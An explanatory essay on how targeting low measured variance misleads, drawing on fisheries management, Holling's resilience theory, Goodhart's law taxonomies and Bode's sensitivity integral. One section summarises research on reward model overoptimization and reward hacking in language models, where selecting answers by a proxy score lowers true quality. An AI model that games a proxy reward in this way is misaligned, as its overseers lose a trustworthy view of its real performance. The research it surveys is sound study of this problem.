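# When Low Variance Becomes the Target: How Smoothing a Measured Signal Can Damage the System Behind It

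## Why steadiness is measured and rewarded

Managers of fisheries, lakes, banks and economies commonly track how much some quantity fluctuates, and many count a drop in fluctuation as a success. Ecologists and economists have found reasons to doubt this. Trying to hold the quantity steady can make the underlying system easier to break, and people may no longer be able to learn much about the system from a quantity that is held steady.

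The International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC), which has managed the halibut fishery shared by Canada and the United States since 1923, counts steady catches in a rule's favor when it chooses how to set the yearly catch limit. Its scientists run candidate rules on a computer model of the stock and grade the results. Under the scheme in IPHC (2019), a rule first had to keep the spawning females above 20% of their unfished level at least 90% of the time. It then had to satisfy an objective called "limit catch variability", and only after that did the size of the catch count. By IPHC (2024), the commission had raised the 90% requirement to 95%, and limiting annual changes was still one of its four priority objectives. Steadiness is also a consideration in tuna fisheries. *A Review of Objectives, Reference Points, and Performance Indicators*, by Taylor, Miller and Duprey, covers variability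 in yield alongside stock status, safety and yield in its survey of five tuna commissions.

The halibut score for steadiness was average annual variability. Fisheries scientists usually compute it by adding up the year-to-year changes in catch, ignoring their sign, and dividing by the total catch of the years in which the changes fell. Suppose, as an invented example, that the catches in four successive years are 40, 36, 42 and 38 million pounds. The changes are 4, 6 and 4, which sum to 14, and 14 divided by 116 is about 12%. The ordinary *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean of 39, is 5. If the catches are instead 42, 40, 38 and 36, the variance is still 5, but the changes sum to only 6 and the score drops to about 5%. A fishery whose catch falls by 2 million pounds every year therefore looks more than twice as steady as one whose catch fluctuates around a constant level.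 A second document from that year, IPHC (2019), records that the commission's advisory board wanted a further metric, such as the share of years in which the catch changes by more than 10%, 15% or 30%. Such a metric would detect sudden jumps that an average hides, but it would miss the gradual decline in this example.

People who depend on halibut want a fishery that lasts. That is the *goal*, the property of the system that they care about. Nobody can measure it directly, so managers use a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for the goal. *Smoothing* is any action that lowers the measured fluctuation of a signal, whether or not the system itself becomes calmer. Examples include capping how far the catch limit may move in one year and recording December's landings in January.

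The halibut commission's preference for steady catches is fairly safe. It values steadiness partly for its own sake, and its floor under the spawning stock excludes harvest rules that would keep catches steady by reducing that stock too far. But a steady record doesn't show whether catches are high or low, so it is a mistake to treat it as evidence that the fishery is sound. Saving Seafood (2021), a trade news site, reported a halibut limit of 39 million pounds for that year, after three years between 36.6 and 38.61 million. These four limits are within 7% of one another, but they are about 40% below the long-term average removals of 64 million pounds that IPHC (2026) gives.

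### What a steady record is worth

People have good reasons to want low variance. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to a household the more it already has. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a common version of this assumption, a fishing family that earns $30,000 one year and $50,000 the next is as well off as it would be on a steady $38,700 (the square root of 30,000 × 50,000). If it cannot save or borrow, it would give up $1,300 a year of average income to avoid the swing. Firms also benefit from steadiness. A processing plant built for the best year stands partly idle in the worst, and a lender who can predict the catch will lend more against a boat. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) describes how sport and commercial fishermen put more money into the fishery when hatcheries on the west coast of North America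 made salmon catches larger and more predictable. They also fished harder, and many of the less productive wild stocks died out locally.

Even a conscientious agency will also drift towards steadiness because budgets run for a year and terms of office for a few, and in that time a manager can report year-to-year change but not the chance of a collapse. Suppose a fishery has a 2% chance of collapsing in any given year. A manager who serves five years has about a 90% chance of leaving without having seen a collapse (0.98⁵). If her policy doubles the yearly risk to 4%, that chance is still about 82%. Her superiors would need to compare many such terms to tell the two policies apart, but they can see a fall in the variability of the catch in the annual report.

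### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about steering by such quantities comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they set targets for the money supply. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far tracked national income, and hence inflation, most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, recounts this in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018). At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, he had remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings the next year, traces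 the law to his paper *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*.

Most people know a different version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Goodhart credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in 1997. Strathern's version is about a measure, such as test marks that no longer reflect what pupils know because their teacher has drilled them for the test. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities. A central bank can keep measuring the money supply with perfect accuracy while the link between money and inflation breaks down. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns real regularities that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

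Goodhart himself calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and he grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed these relationships anyway. He also points out in his entry that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may adjust their own behaviour or ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the figures.

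*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) restates the idea as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four variants. When the proxy is low variance, the relationship is that calm systems tend to be sound. This is reasonable to believe of systems that nobody is trying to calm. Whether it remains true once someone tries depends on why the calm systems were calm in the first place.

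### A ball in a valley

Ecologists often picture a system as a ball in a hilly landscape. The ball's position is the state of the system, such as the number of fish in a lake. The slopes are the forces that push the state back towards the valley floor, while unpredictable events such as weather and disease keep jostling the ball. A ridge separates this valley from a second one. The ball can rest on either valley floor, so the two floors are *alternative stable states*. The ridge is a *threshold*, a level beyond which the system moves to a different state and does not readily return.

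Some grazing land in the western United States seems to have crossed a threshold. Where cattle grazed and people suppressed fires, shrubs and trees such as mesquite invaded the grass. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, cites a 17-year experiment on such land in which removing the cattle did not bring back the grass once the trees were large and dense enough to use up most of the moisture.

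*Resilience* is the size of disturbance a system can absorb without crossing a threshold. In the picture, it is the hardest push the ball can take without going over the ridge. Engineers often use the word instead for how fast the ball rolls back after a small push. Holling called this speed of return "stability" in 1973 and "engineering resilience" in 1996.

Heavier fishing, or more fertiliser washing into a lake, can change the landscape by making the valley shallower or bringing the ridge closer, so that a smaller shove can push the system over it. The *safe operating space* is the range of such conditions within which crossing a known threshold is unlikely. It is different from the valley, which is a range of states and which Holling called the "domain of attraction".

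A simple calculation shows why a calm system is not necessarily a resilient one. Suppose the slope pulls the ball back at a rate *k* times its distance from the floor, while random shocks of strength σ knock it about. As long as the ball stays near the floor, the variance of its position settles at σ²/(2*k*), which does not depend on the distance to the ridge. Let σ be 0.5. In a steep, narrow valley with *k* = 2 and the ridge 1 unit away, the ball typically strays about 0.25 units from the floor. In a broad valley with *k* = 0.5 and the ridge 5 units away, it strays about 0.5 units. The second ball typically strays twice as far, but a single shove of 2 units would send the first over its ridge and leave the second well inside its valley.

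### Restless forests and calm fisheries

Holling found examples of both kinds. In the spruce and fir forests of eastern Canada, the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that feeds on the trees, had broken out six times since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks it was very rare. An outbreak needs mature stands of fir and a run of unusually dry years. The budworm then multiplies faster than its predators and parasites can control it, destroys most of the mature balsam fir, and collapses when it runs out of food. These outbreaks keep the forest mixed, because fir outcompetes spruce and birch between outbreaks and the budworm kills mostly fir. The budworm population varies enormously, but the forest, the insect and its enemies have all persisted, and Holling argues that they persist because of the swings.

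Holling's opposite case is the fish of the Great Lakes. From 1898 to 1940, the catch of lake trout in Lake Michigan stayed around six million pounds a year. It then rose for four years, after which the population fell almost to nothing by the 1950s as natural reproduction failed completely. A manager whose career fell within the steady period could have retired with an excellent record. The trigger seems to have been the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the lakes via a ship canal. But there were very few lampreys at the time, and he concludes that fishing had already reduced the stock's resilience so much that another unexpected event would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not.

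The catch record doesn't fully support that conclusion. Holling had no separate measurement of resilience and inferred its loss from the collapse, for which a new predator is a serious alternative explanation. Fishing also removed trout from the lake rather than just evening out their numbers. The trout are therefore good evidence that a catch can stay steady while the stock is fragile, but not that the steadiness caused the fragility. Holling admits that his sample of cases is "inevitably biased" and that some badly disturbed systems have recovered fully.

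An analysis he cites of thirty years of records on Canada's major forest insects offers broader support. Populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely and survived extreme years, while those in mild climates were more constant and coped worse with a rare extreme. This pattern across many populations is stronger evidence than a single collapse. But the insects had long been adapting to different climates, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen to one of these populations if someone reduced its fluctuations.

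### Holling and Meffe's thesis

In 1973 Holling thought it "at least conceivable" that managing for a constant yield could raise the risk of extinction. Holling and Meffe argued more firmly in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (1996) that when managers reduce the natural range of variation in a system, it becomes less resilient, and crises follow. In their account, an agency that succeeds at first loses sight of its purpose, cuts research and monitoring, and concentrates on controlling more efficiently, while the industries around it come to depend on the control and demand more. Their "Golden Rule" is that management "should strive to retain critical types and ranges of natural variation" so that resource systems stay resilient.

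In the ball-and-valley picture, smoothing does harm only if it changes the landscape. If the landscape stays the same, less jostling means the ball strays less, and the ridge is as far away as before. Holling's 1996 essay describes how smoothing might change the landscape, using African grasslands as an example. Wild herds used to graze the land in intense bursts, with periods of recovery between them. Two groups of grasses grew there side by side. One was deep-rooted and withstood both grazing and drought, while the other was more productive but put its growth above ground, where drought could kill it. Each burst of grazing held back the productive grasses and gave the hardy ones a chance to grow. Ranchers then stocked the land with cattle at a constant, moderate level. The productive grasses became dominant everywhere, and for some years the land yielded more. But the hardy grasses had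 been protecting the soil and its water, and without enough of them, a drought that the old grassland would have survived could turn it into scrub.

Holling also tested his hypothesis on warm-blooded animals, an awkward case because they flourish while keeping their temperature nearly constant. He compared the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive: about 40 degrees centigrade for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded water animals, and 20 for birds and mammals. He concluded that less variation "inevitably" means less resilience in the part under regulation, though three groups of animals are weak evidence for so strong a claim. Holling attributes the success of birds and mammals to the way they regulate temperature, with five overlapping mechanisms, none especially efficient, that keep responding to the body's actual temperature. He adds that a constant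 internal temperature lets an animal range over far more variable surroundings.

The thesis is hard to test for two reasons. First, the Golden Rule protects only "critical" variation, and unless somebody says beforehand which variation is critical, neither collapse nor survival can count against it. Second, the theory combines several causes. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, complains that the theory is stated informally and inconsistently even in its founding texts, and he separates the causes. Central control may weaken a system by suppressing its variation or by imposing uniform rules that do not suit local conditions. In the second case, the collapse of a tightly managed resource is no evidence about variance. A fair test would hold the average pressure on a system constant, change only how much that pressure fluctuates, and measure how large a shock the system survives.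 The grasslands come closest of Holling's examples, but the ranchers there changed the species of grazer as well as the rhythm of grazing.

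## How selecting for low measured variance misleads

Holling and Meffe write about managers who change a system by calming it. But a record of low variance can mislead people even when nobody has touched the system, if someone picked it as the calmest of many. Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy begins with this kind of selection. In their model, a regulator who cannot observe the goal sets a cut-off on the proxy and keeps whatever clears it. That alone can produce two of their four variants of Goodhart's law. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in the proxy. In *extremal* Goodhart, the regulator selects extreme values of the proxy, which arise in conditions where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. In the other two variants, someone's action breaks that relation. The regulator's own intervention does so in *causal* Goodhart, and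 people with different aims do so in *adversarial* Goodhart.

### The calmest of a hundred ponds

Suppose an authority takes 12 independent oxygen readings from each of 100 identical ponds, and the readings in every pond follow a normal distribution with a true variance of 1. The variances it measures will still differ from pond to pond, because 12 readings are too few to estimate a variance precisely. The lowest will typically be about 0.25 and the highest about 2.35.

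The figure for the calmest pond comes from the standard result that eleven times the measured variance follows a chi-squared distribution with 11 degrees of freedom. A value from this distribution is below 2.8 about 0.7% of the time, so a hundred draws have an even chance of including at least one. A value of 2.8 corresponds to a measured variance of 2.8/11, or about 0.25.

That pond is no calmer than the rest, so if the authority takes 12 new readings there, it should expect a variance of 1. Searching more ponds makes the lowest measured variance more misleading. Among 10,000 such ponds, it would typically be about 0.1. Taking more readings from each pond reduces the error, and with 52 readings each, the lowest variance among a hundred ponds would be about 0.58.

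An authority can easily mistake this effect for its own success. Suppose it treats the ten ponds with the highest measured variance, and the treatment does nothing. Their measured variance averaged about 1.9 beforehand and will average about 1 afterwards, so the treatment will seem to have cut fluctuation almost in half.

Real ponds differ, so a low reading is usually some evidence of a calm pond. The evidence is stronger when the differences between ponds are larger relative to the error. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model for this variant, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Higher scores are better in the model, so let the proxy be a *calm score*, equal to minus the logarithm of the measured variance. For now, let the goal *G* be the pond's true calm on the same scale, with mean μ and variance σ_G². The score is *M* = *G* + ε, where the error ε is independent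 of *G* and has mean zero and variance σ_ε².

To predict *G* from *M*, look for a number *b* such that the remainder *G* − *bM* has no correlation with *M*. The covariance of *G* and *M* is σ_G², since the error is independent of *G*, and the variance of *M* is σ_G² + σ_ε². So *b* must satisfy σ_G² − *b*(σ_G² + σ_ε²) = 0, which gives

*b* = σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ε²).

When *G* and ε are both normal, a remainder that has no correlation with *M* is also independent of it, so learning the score does not change what we should expect the remainder to be. It follows that

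E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = μ + *b*(*m* − μ).

The expected goal lies a fraction *b* of the way from the average to the score. For the identical ponds, σ_G² is zero, so *b* is zero and the score gives no information about the goal. If the ponds' true calm varies as much as the error does, *b* is one half. A pond whose measured variance is a quarter of the typical value then has an expected true variance of about half the typical value, because halving a logarithm means taking a square root. With 52 readings from each pond, *b* would rise to about 0.83 if the readings were independent, but readings taken close together in one pond rarely are.

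People want a sound pond, though, and calm is only a sign of soundness. Suppose true calm has a correlation of 0.5 with soundness. If *b* is 0.5, the measured score's correlation with soundness is only about 0.35 (0.5 × √0.5). The pond that scores calmest out of a hundred is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average score, so we should expect its soundness to be only about 0.9 standard deviations above average.

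If independent normal error is the only problem, the pond with the lowest measured variance is still the best choice, even though the authority would find it less calm than measured. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula and point out that in this case the goal would always rise with the proxy.

### When very low variance is a bad sign

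Selecting more strictly for low measured variance can make matters worse if the relation between variance and the system's soundness changes at extremely low variance. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this happens.

In one, which they call *model insufficiency*, a single relation holds over the whole range, but people have learned a simplified version of it from part of the range. Oxygen in ponds could behave like this. Algal blooms make oxygen swing widely between day and night, so the variance falls as the blooms shrink and the pond gets healthier. But living things cause the swings by producing oxygen in daylight and using it up in the dark, so oxygen would hardly fluctuate in a pond with almost nothing alive in it. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, health on a scale of 0 to 100 equals 320*v*/(1 + *v*)², where *v* is the variance.

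| Variance | Actual health | Forecast from a straight line (91 − 10*v*) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51 | 51 |
| 3 | 60 | 61 |
| 2 | 71 | 71 |
| 1 | 80 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 86 |
| 0.25 | 51 | 89 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 90 |

A manager who had only seen ponds with variances between 1 and 4 would trust the straight line, which is never wrong by more than about a point in that range. She would then choose the pond with a variance of 0.1, expecting a health of 90, and get 26. She would not have foreseen this by collecting more data in the same range, because the curve and the line are nearly the same there.

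The other way is a *change in regime*, where a different process produces the proxy beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, so its highest readings go with more damage than the relation at lower wind speeds would predict. In their simple model, the goal equals the proxy plus a constant, and the constant changes at the boundary.

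A jammed sensor returns the same number every time, so its measured variance is zero whatever happens in the pond. Suppose an authority monitors 1,000 ponds and ten of the sensors have jammed at random. If it picks the 100 ponds with the lowest measured variance, 90 of them have working sensors, and the selection still favours healthier ponds. If it picks only ten, it gets the ten with jammed sensors, which are on average no healthier than the rest. So as the cut-off gets stricter, the expected health of the chosen ponds rises and then drops back to the average. It drops below the average if sensors jam more often in ponds choked with weed. Similarly, the recorded price of a share that nobody trades does not move, and an owner who mistakes that for safety may find no buyer when she needs one.

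Readings from calmer ponds would correct the manager's straight line, but no number of extra readings from a jammed sensor will help. Somebody has to check the sensor, for example by lifting it out of the water to see whether the reading changes.

### How large the errors can get

A jammed sensor produces an infinitely large error on the calm scale, because the logarithm falls without limit as the measured variance approaches zero. Whether strict selection is safe depends largely on how common very large errors are, which statisticians describe as the thickness of the error's *tail*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work this out for several kinds of error. They add an independent error to the goal to get a score, keep only the top fraction of scores, and ask whether a higher score among those still goes with a higher goal.

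With normal errors, which have thin tails, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. Exponential errors have a somewhat thicker tail, in which each extra unit of size makes an error rarer by the same factor. If the goal also has a maximum, then as selection gets stricter the goal rises at first and then levels off. Power-law errors are dangerous because their tail is so thick that doubling the size of an error only divides its frequency by a fixed number. The goal then rises, falls sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection.

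As long as the sensors work, ordinary sampling error in the measured variance behaves like the exponential case. The chance that 12 readings from a pond with true variance *v* give a measured variance below some very low cut-off *s* is roughly proportional to (*s*/*v*) to the power 5.5. A pond with a true variance of 0.5 is therefore about 45 times as likely to pass as one with a true variance of 1, and lowering the cut-off further doesn't change this ratio. Beyond a certain point, a stricter authority approves fewer ponds, but they are no better on average.

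With power-law errors, the correlation between score and true value can even turn negative among the top scores, because the average amount by which these errors exceed a threshold grows in proportion to the threshold. For example, if errors above 10 average 15, those above 9 average 13.5. With a cut-off score of 10, an item worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, so the items worth 0 that pass score 15 on average. An item worth 1 needs an error of only 9, so those that pass average 14.5, which is lower even though they are worth more.

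El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from this for thick-tailed errors. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few measures of a lake or a bank track the goal that closely. The rule is too strict when errors are thin-tailed. It also fails when the goal has a thicker tail than the error, because the highest scores then mostly belong to items that are exceptional.

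Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently thicker tail than the goal's, the goal's expected value approaches its overall average as the score rises. If the error's tail is thin enough and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value rises without limit.

These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. The lifeless pond violates that assumption, because a pond's calm score overstates its health most when its health is worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. When goal and error are both normal and have a covariance *c*, the fraction *b* becomes (σ_G² + *c*)/(σ_G² + σ_ε² + 2*c*). They show that if the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal still rises with the score even as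 the correlation among the top scores disappears, a case they call "benign". But if the error varies more than the goal and tends to be highest in the worst cases, selecting for a high score can lower the expected goal, even when both are normal. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, the error a variance of 4, and the covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra unit of score lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a unit.

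Majka and El-Mhamdi also found an exception to the rule that thick tails do more damage. In their example, the goal has an exponential distribution, and the error follows a power law but tends to be large where the goal is small. Selection drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner. Doubling the cut-off divides the expected goal by 4 if the power is 3, and by 16 if it is 5. An authority therefore needs to know both how often large errors occur and which ponds have them.

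El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case has the same cause. They constructed an error that averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its thickest tail where the goal is lowest. Strict enough selection then makes the expected goal worse without limit. Checking only the average and spread of the errors would not reveal the problem. A high overall correlation also gives little protection. In a simulation of programs that recommend content to a user, they used a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape the user's taste. Across 100,000 candidate programs, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The candidate with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539.

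### What experiments found

Most of the measurements come from AI researchers, because they can select among a program's outputs ten thousand times over. That would be hard to do with lakes. Gao and colleagues worked with reward models, programs that score a language model's answers roughly as people would. One large reward model represented the goal. Smaller ones, trained on which answer in each pair the large model scored higher, served as proxies. In one set of experiments, a language model wrote *n* answers to each question and the researchers selected the one the proxy scored highest.

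Gao and colleagues measured how far this selection moved the answers from the model's ordinary output, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For the best of *n* answers, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 6 for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the goal score followed *d*(α − β*d*), where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The score rises until *d* reaches α/(2β) and then falls. They chose this formula using runs of up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results of a run of 60,000. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the winning answers were increasingly unlike those the proxy had learned from.

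Training on a proxy doesn't always make the true reward fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, paired true and proxy rewards at random in small simulated worlds and trained agents on the proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They explain the fall by treating the possible behaviours as a many-sided solid and each reward as a direction through it. If the two directions are not too far apart, an agent moving in the proxy's direction also gains true reward at first. When it reaches the surface, it has to slide along a face towards the corner that is best for the proxy, which can lower the true reward. They used this geometry to derive a rule for stopping training early.

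More recently, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that for picking the best of *n*, and for a broad class of similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. A single turning point is easy to find by trial, and they give a procedure for this, but it requires some measurements of the true reward. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the point of harm in advance. The two positions are compatible. A lake authority cannot work out from variance records alone how strict it can safely be, but it could find out by selecting ponds at several cut-offs and inspecting a few from each.

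Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much inspection of that kind helps. They found that the gain from selection grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to learn the proxy. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely fitted the predicted dependence on data. When the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising that number to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. They liken the task to choosing among independent normal variables using noisy comparisons, which is close to the search for the calmest pond.

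An easier remedy may be to distrust unfamiliar scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose and then fell as the number of sampled answers grew. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from the score of each unfamiliar answer, accuracy kept improving. The authority could likewise mark down any pond whose variance is far below that of the ponds it has inspected. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for restraint. In its model, a sufficiently capable optimiser of a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal, but a suitably limited optimiser can still improve on the present. It is unclear how well this model describes any real manager, since a lake authority is a very weak optimiser by comparison.

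### When people act on the proxy

Making a pond calm, unlike picking one that is already calm, may change what its calm indicates. This is causal Goodhart. Suppose that deep ponds tend to be both calm and sound, because a large volume of water absorbs shocks. If an authority digs every pond to the same depth, it improves them all, but the remaining differences in variance indicate little about which ponds are sound, because depth was the reason calm indicated soundness. Manheim and Garrabrant call this intervening on a shared cause, and they note that it need not leave anyone worse off. If the authority instead installs pumps that steady the oxygen near the sensor, it changes the metric without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of such manipulation is a teacher who alters grades. Neither mistake requires bad data, since an authority that knew the original relation between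 calm and soundness perfectly could still destroy it by intervening.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people make the metric misleading. Suppose an inspector renews the licences of the calmest ponds. A keeper can make his pond look calm by hanging the sensor in a sheltered corner, and the keepers who save the most money by neglecting their ponds have the most reason to do so. The inspector's list then fills up with neglected ponds. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with a regulator whose metric is her goal plus some quantity *X*, here the shelter of the sensor, and an agent who selects for his own goal multiplied by *X*. If *X* is as often negative as positive, this product has no correlation with the agent's goal across all cases, so a survey of every pond might reveal no connection. The connection appears only among the ponds that the regulator selects, where *X* tends to be high. A regulator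 can also cause the problem herself by paying for results. In one story, which may be a legend, colonial officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Managers who earn more for steady profits have a similar reason to smooth their firms' accounts.

### Does regressional error belong under Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online post about an earlier version of the scheme, argues that regressional error is not what Goodhart's law is about. In its basketball example, height is an imperfect guide to ability, so the tallest candidate will probably not be the best player. But if seven-foot players are better on average than players who are six foot three, height is as good a guide among tall people as it was before, and no regularity has collapsed. Since everyone already knows that imperfect measurement gives imperfect results,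 the post argues for keeping the law's name for failures beyond that unavoidable error. It acknowledges that correlations usually weaken at the top of a range.

For normal, independent errors, the objection is right in practice, because the pond that measures calmest remains the best bet. But it depends on the relation between measurement and goal holding at the top of the range, and Kwa and colleagues prove that independent error alone can break that relation. In their model nobody intervenes or cheats, and the process generating the errors never changes. If the error has a thick enough tail, strict selection still brings the goal back to its average. The regularity collapses under pressure, much as Goodhart described. Someone who accepts the objection could reply that thick-tailed error belongs under extremal Goodhart, and the jammed sensor does fit both descriptions. Under either name,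 the authority needs to find out how often its sensors jam, and in which ponds.

The post also criticizes "adversarial" as too broad to be useful and suggests dividing it into cases where an incentive has its maximum in the wrong place, cases where the maximum is right but the incentive pushes people the wrong way at some point along the path, and cases where an agent corrupts the information that reaches the person in charge. A reply to the post, apparently Manheim's judging by its content, accepts that the category was less clear than the others and points to later work on cases with several agents. According to that work, every such failure could also happen to a single agent, and misaligned goals or poor coordination only trigger it. The keeper's sheltered sensor fits this account well, because it would mislead the inspector just as badly if it had drifted into the corner by itself. Sheltering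 the sensor adds an error that is largest where the pond is worst, which is the pattern behind El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case.

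## Why cutting fast fluctuations can enlarge slow ones

The keeper who hangs his sensor in a sheltered corner doesn't change the pond. But a manager who controls the system and records it accurately can lower the measured fluctuation and still make the system stray further from its normal state. This can happen when she watches only *short-term variance*, the fluctuation over the few periods that a dashboard covers, such as year-to-year change.

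Suppose a lake's summer level depends on the previous winter's rain. One winter's rain gives no information about the next, so the yearly deviations from the normal level are independent, and their variance is 1. People on the shore dislike abrupt changes, so the authority judges its manager on how much the level changes from one summer to the next. She uses a sluice gate to carry 60% of last year's deviation forward, holding water back after a high summer and releasing more after a low one. If *x*(*t*) is the deviation in year *t* and *e*(*t*) is the effect of that winter's rain, the level now follows

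*x*(*t*) = 0.6 *x*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*).

Before the rule, the year-to-year change was the difference between two independent shocks, so its variance was 2. Under the rule, the total variance *V* satisfies *V* = 0.36*V* + 1, which gives about 1.56. The year-to-year change is now *e*(*t*) − 0.4*x*(*t* − 1), with a variance of 1 + 0.16 × 1.56, or 1.25. The manager's dashboard shows that the variance of this change has fallen by more than a third. A score based on the average absolute change, like the halibut commission's, would fall by about a fifth.

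But the total variance has risen from 1 to 1.56. If the shocks follow a normal distribution and the lake has a threshold 3 units below its normal level, the chance that the lake is below the threshold in a given year rises from 0.13% to 0.82%. In the ball-and-valley picture, the manager has made the slopes gentler. The ball moves less from one year to the next because it rolls back more slowly, so the shocks of successive years accumulate.

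### The spectrum

The *spectrum* breaks down a signal's variance by frequency, from fast swings to slow ones, so we can use it to see where the extra variance went. We treat the record as a sum of waves of different lengths. A wave of frequency ω (in radians per year) repeats every 2π/ω years. The fastest wave that yearly data can show has ω = π and goes up one year and down the next, while the slowest waves have frequencies near zero. The height of the spectrum at a frequency, *f*(ω), is the *power* of that wave. If we scale the spectrum so that its average height equals the total variance, independent shocks with a variance of 1 (a form of *white noise*) have a flat spectrum of height 1.

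The spectrum of the managed lake is

*f*(ω) = 1 / (1.36 − 1.2 cos ω).

For two-year swings cos ω is −1, so their power has fallen from 1 to 0.39. For the slowest swings cos ω is close to 1, and their power has risen to 6.25. Power has fallen for swings shorter than about five years and risen for longer ones. The variance of ten-year averages of the lake's level has risen about fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.51.

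The dashboard hardly shows these larger slow swings. The variance of the year-to-year change is the average of 2(1 − cos ω)*f*(ω) over all frequencies, so a two-year swing has a weight of 4 and a twenty-year swing has a weight of about 0.1. The weight approaches zero as swings get slower.

A manager who cares only about this score has no reason to stop at 60%. If she carries forward a fraction *a* of each deviation, the variance of the yearly change is 2/(1 + *a*) and the total variance is 1/(1 − *a*²). At 90%, the variance of the yearly change is 1.05, the total variance is 5.26, and the slowest swings have 100 times their original power. The score can never go below 1, because every change includes a new, unforeseeable shock. As the score approaches 1, the total variance grows without bound.

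### Bode's constraint

In the 1930s the engineer Hendrik Bode found that feedback control in general faces trade-offs of this kind. Brock and Durlauf (2004), in *Elements of a Theory of Design Limits to Optimal Policy*, set out the version for data recorded at regular intervals and applied it to economic policy.

Let *f*₀(ω) be the spectrum without control and *f*₁(ω) the spectrum with it. The *sensitivity function* *S*(ω) describes what control does to a wave of frequency ω, and its absolute value |*S*(ω)| is the factor by which control multiplies the wave's height. Power is proportional to the square of height, so *f*₁(ω) = |*S*(ω)|² *f*₀(ω). If the system would settle down by itself after a shock, and the controller cannot act on the current shock, then

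∫ ln |*S*(ω)|² dω = 0, with ω running from −π to π.

The range includes negative frequencies because each wave appears twice, as ω and −ω. The logarithm is negative where control shrinks a wave and positive where control enlarges it, and its negative and positive parts must cancel over the whole range. If control halves the power over half the range, it must therefore at least double the power somewhere in the other half. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another. The engineer Gunter Stein prefers "conservation of sensitivity dirt" (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019, *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*).

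The constraint holds because the manager chooses her action from earlier readings, so an observer who knows her rule and those readings can predict it. Her action therefore changes only the part of each year's level that can be forecast from earlier years, not the forecast error. In the lake example, the rule changes the best forecast from zero to 0.6*x*(*t* − 1), but the forecast error is *e*(*t*) in both cases. A classical formula by Kolmogorov and Szegő, which *Asymptotic Performance of Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2025) states for normally distributed series, links this error to the spectrum. With the scaling used here, the logarithm of the error's variance equals the average of ln *f*(ω). Since control leaves the error unchanged, it leaves that average unchanged too, so the logarithm of *f*₁/*f*₀ must average zero.

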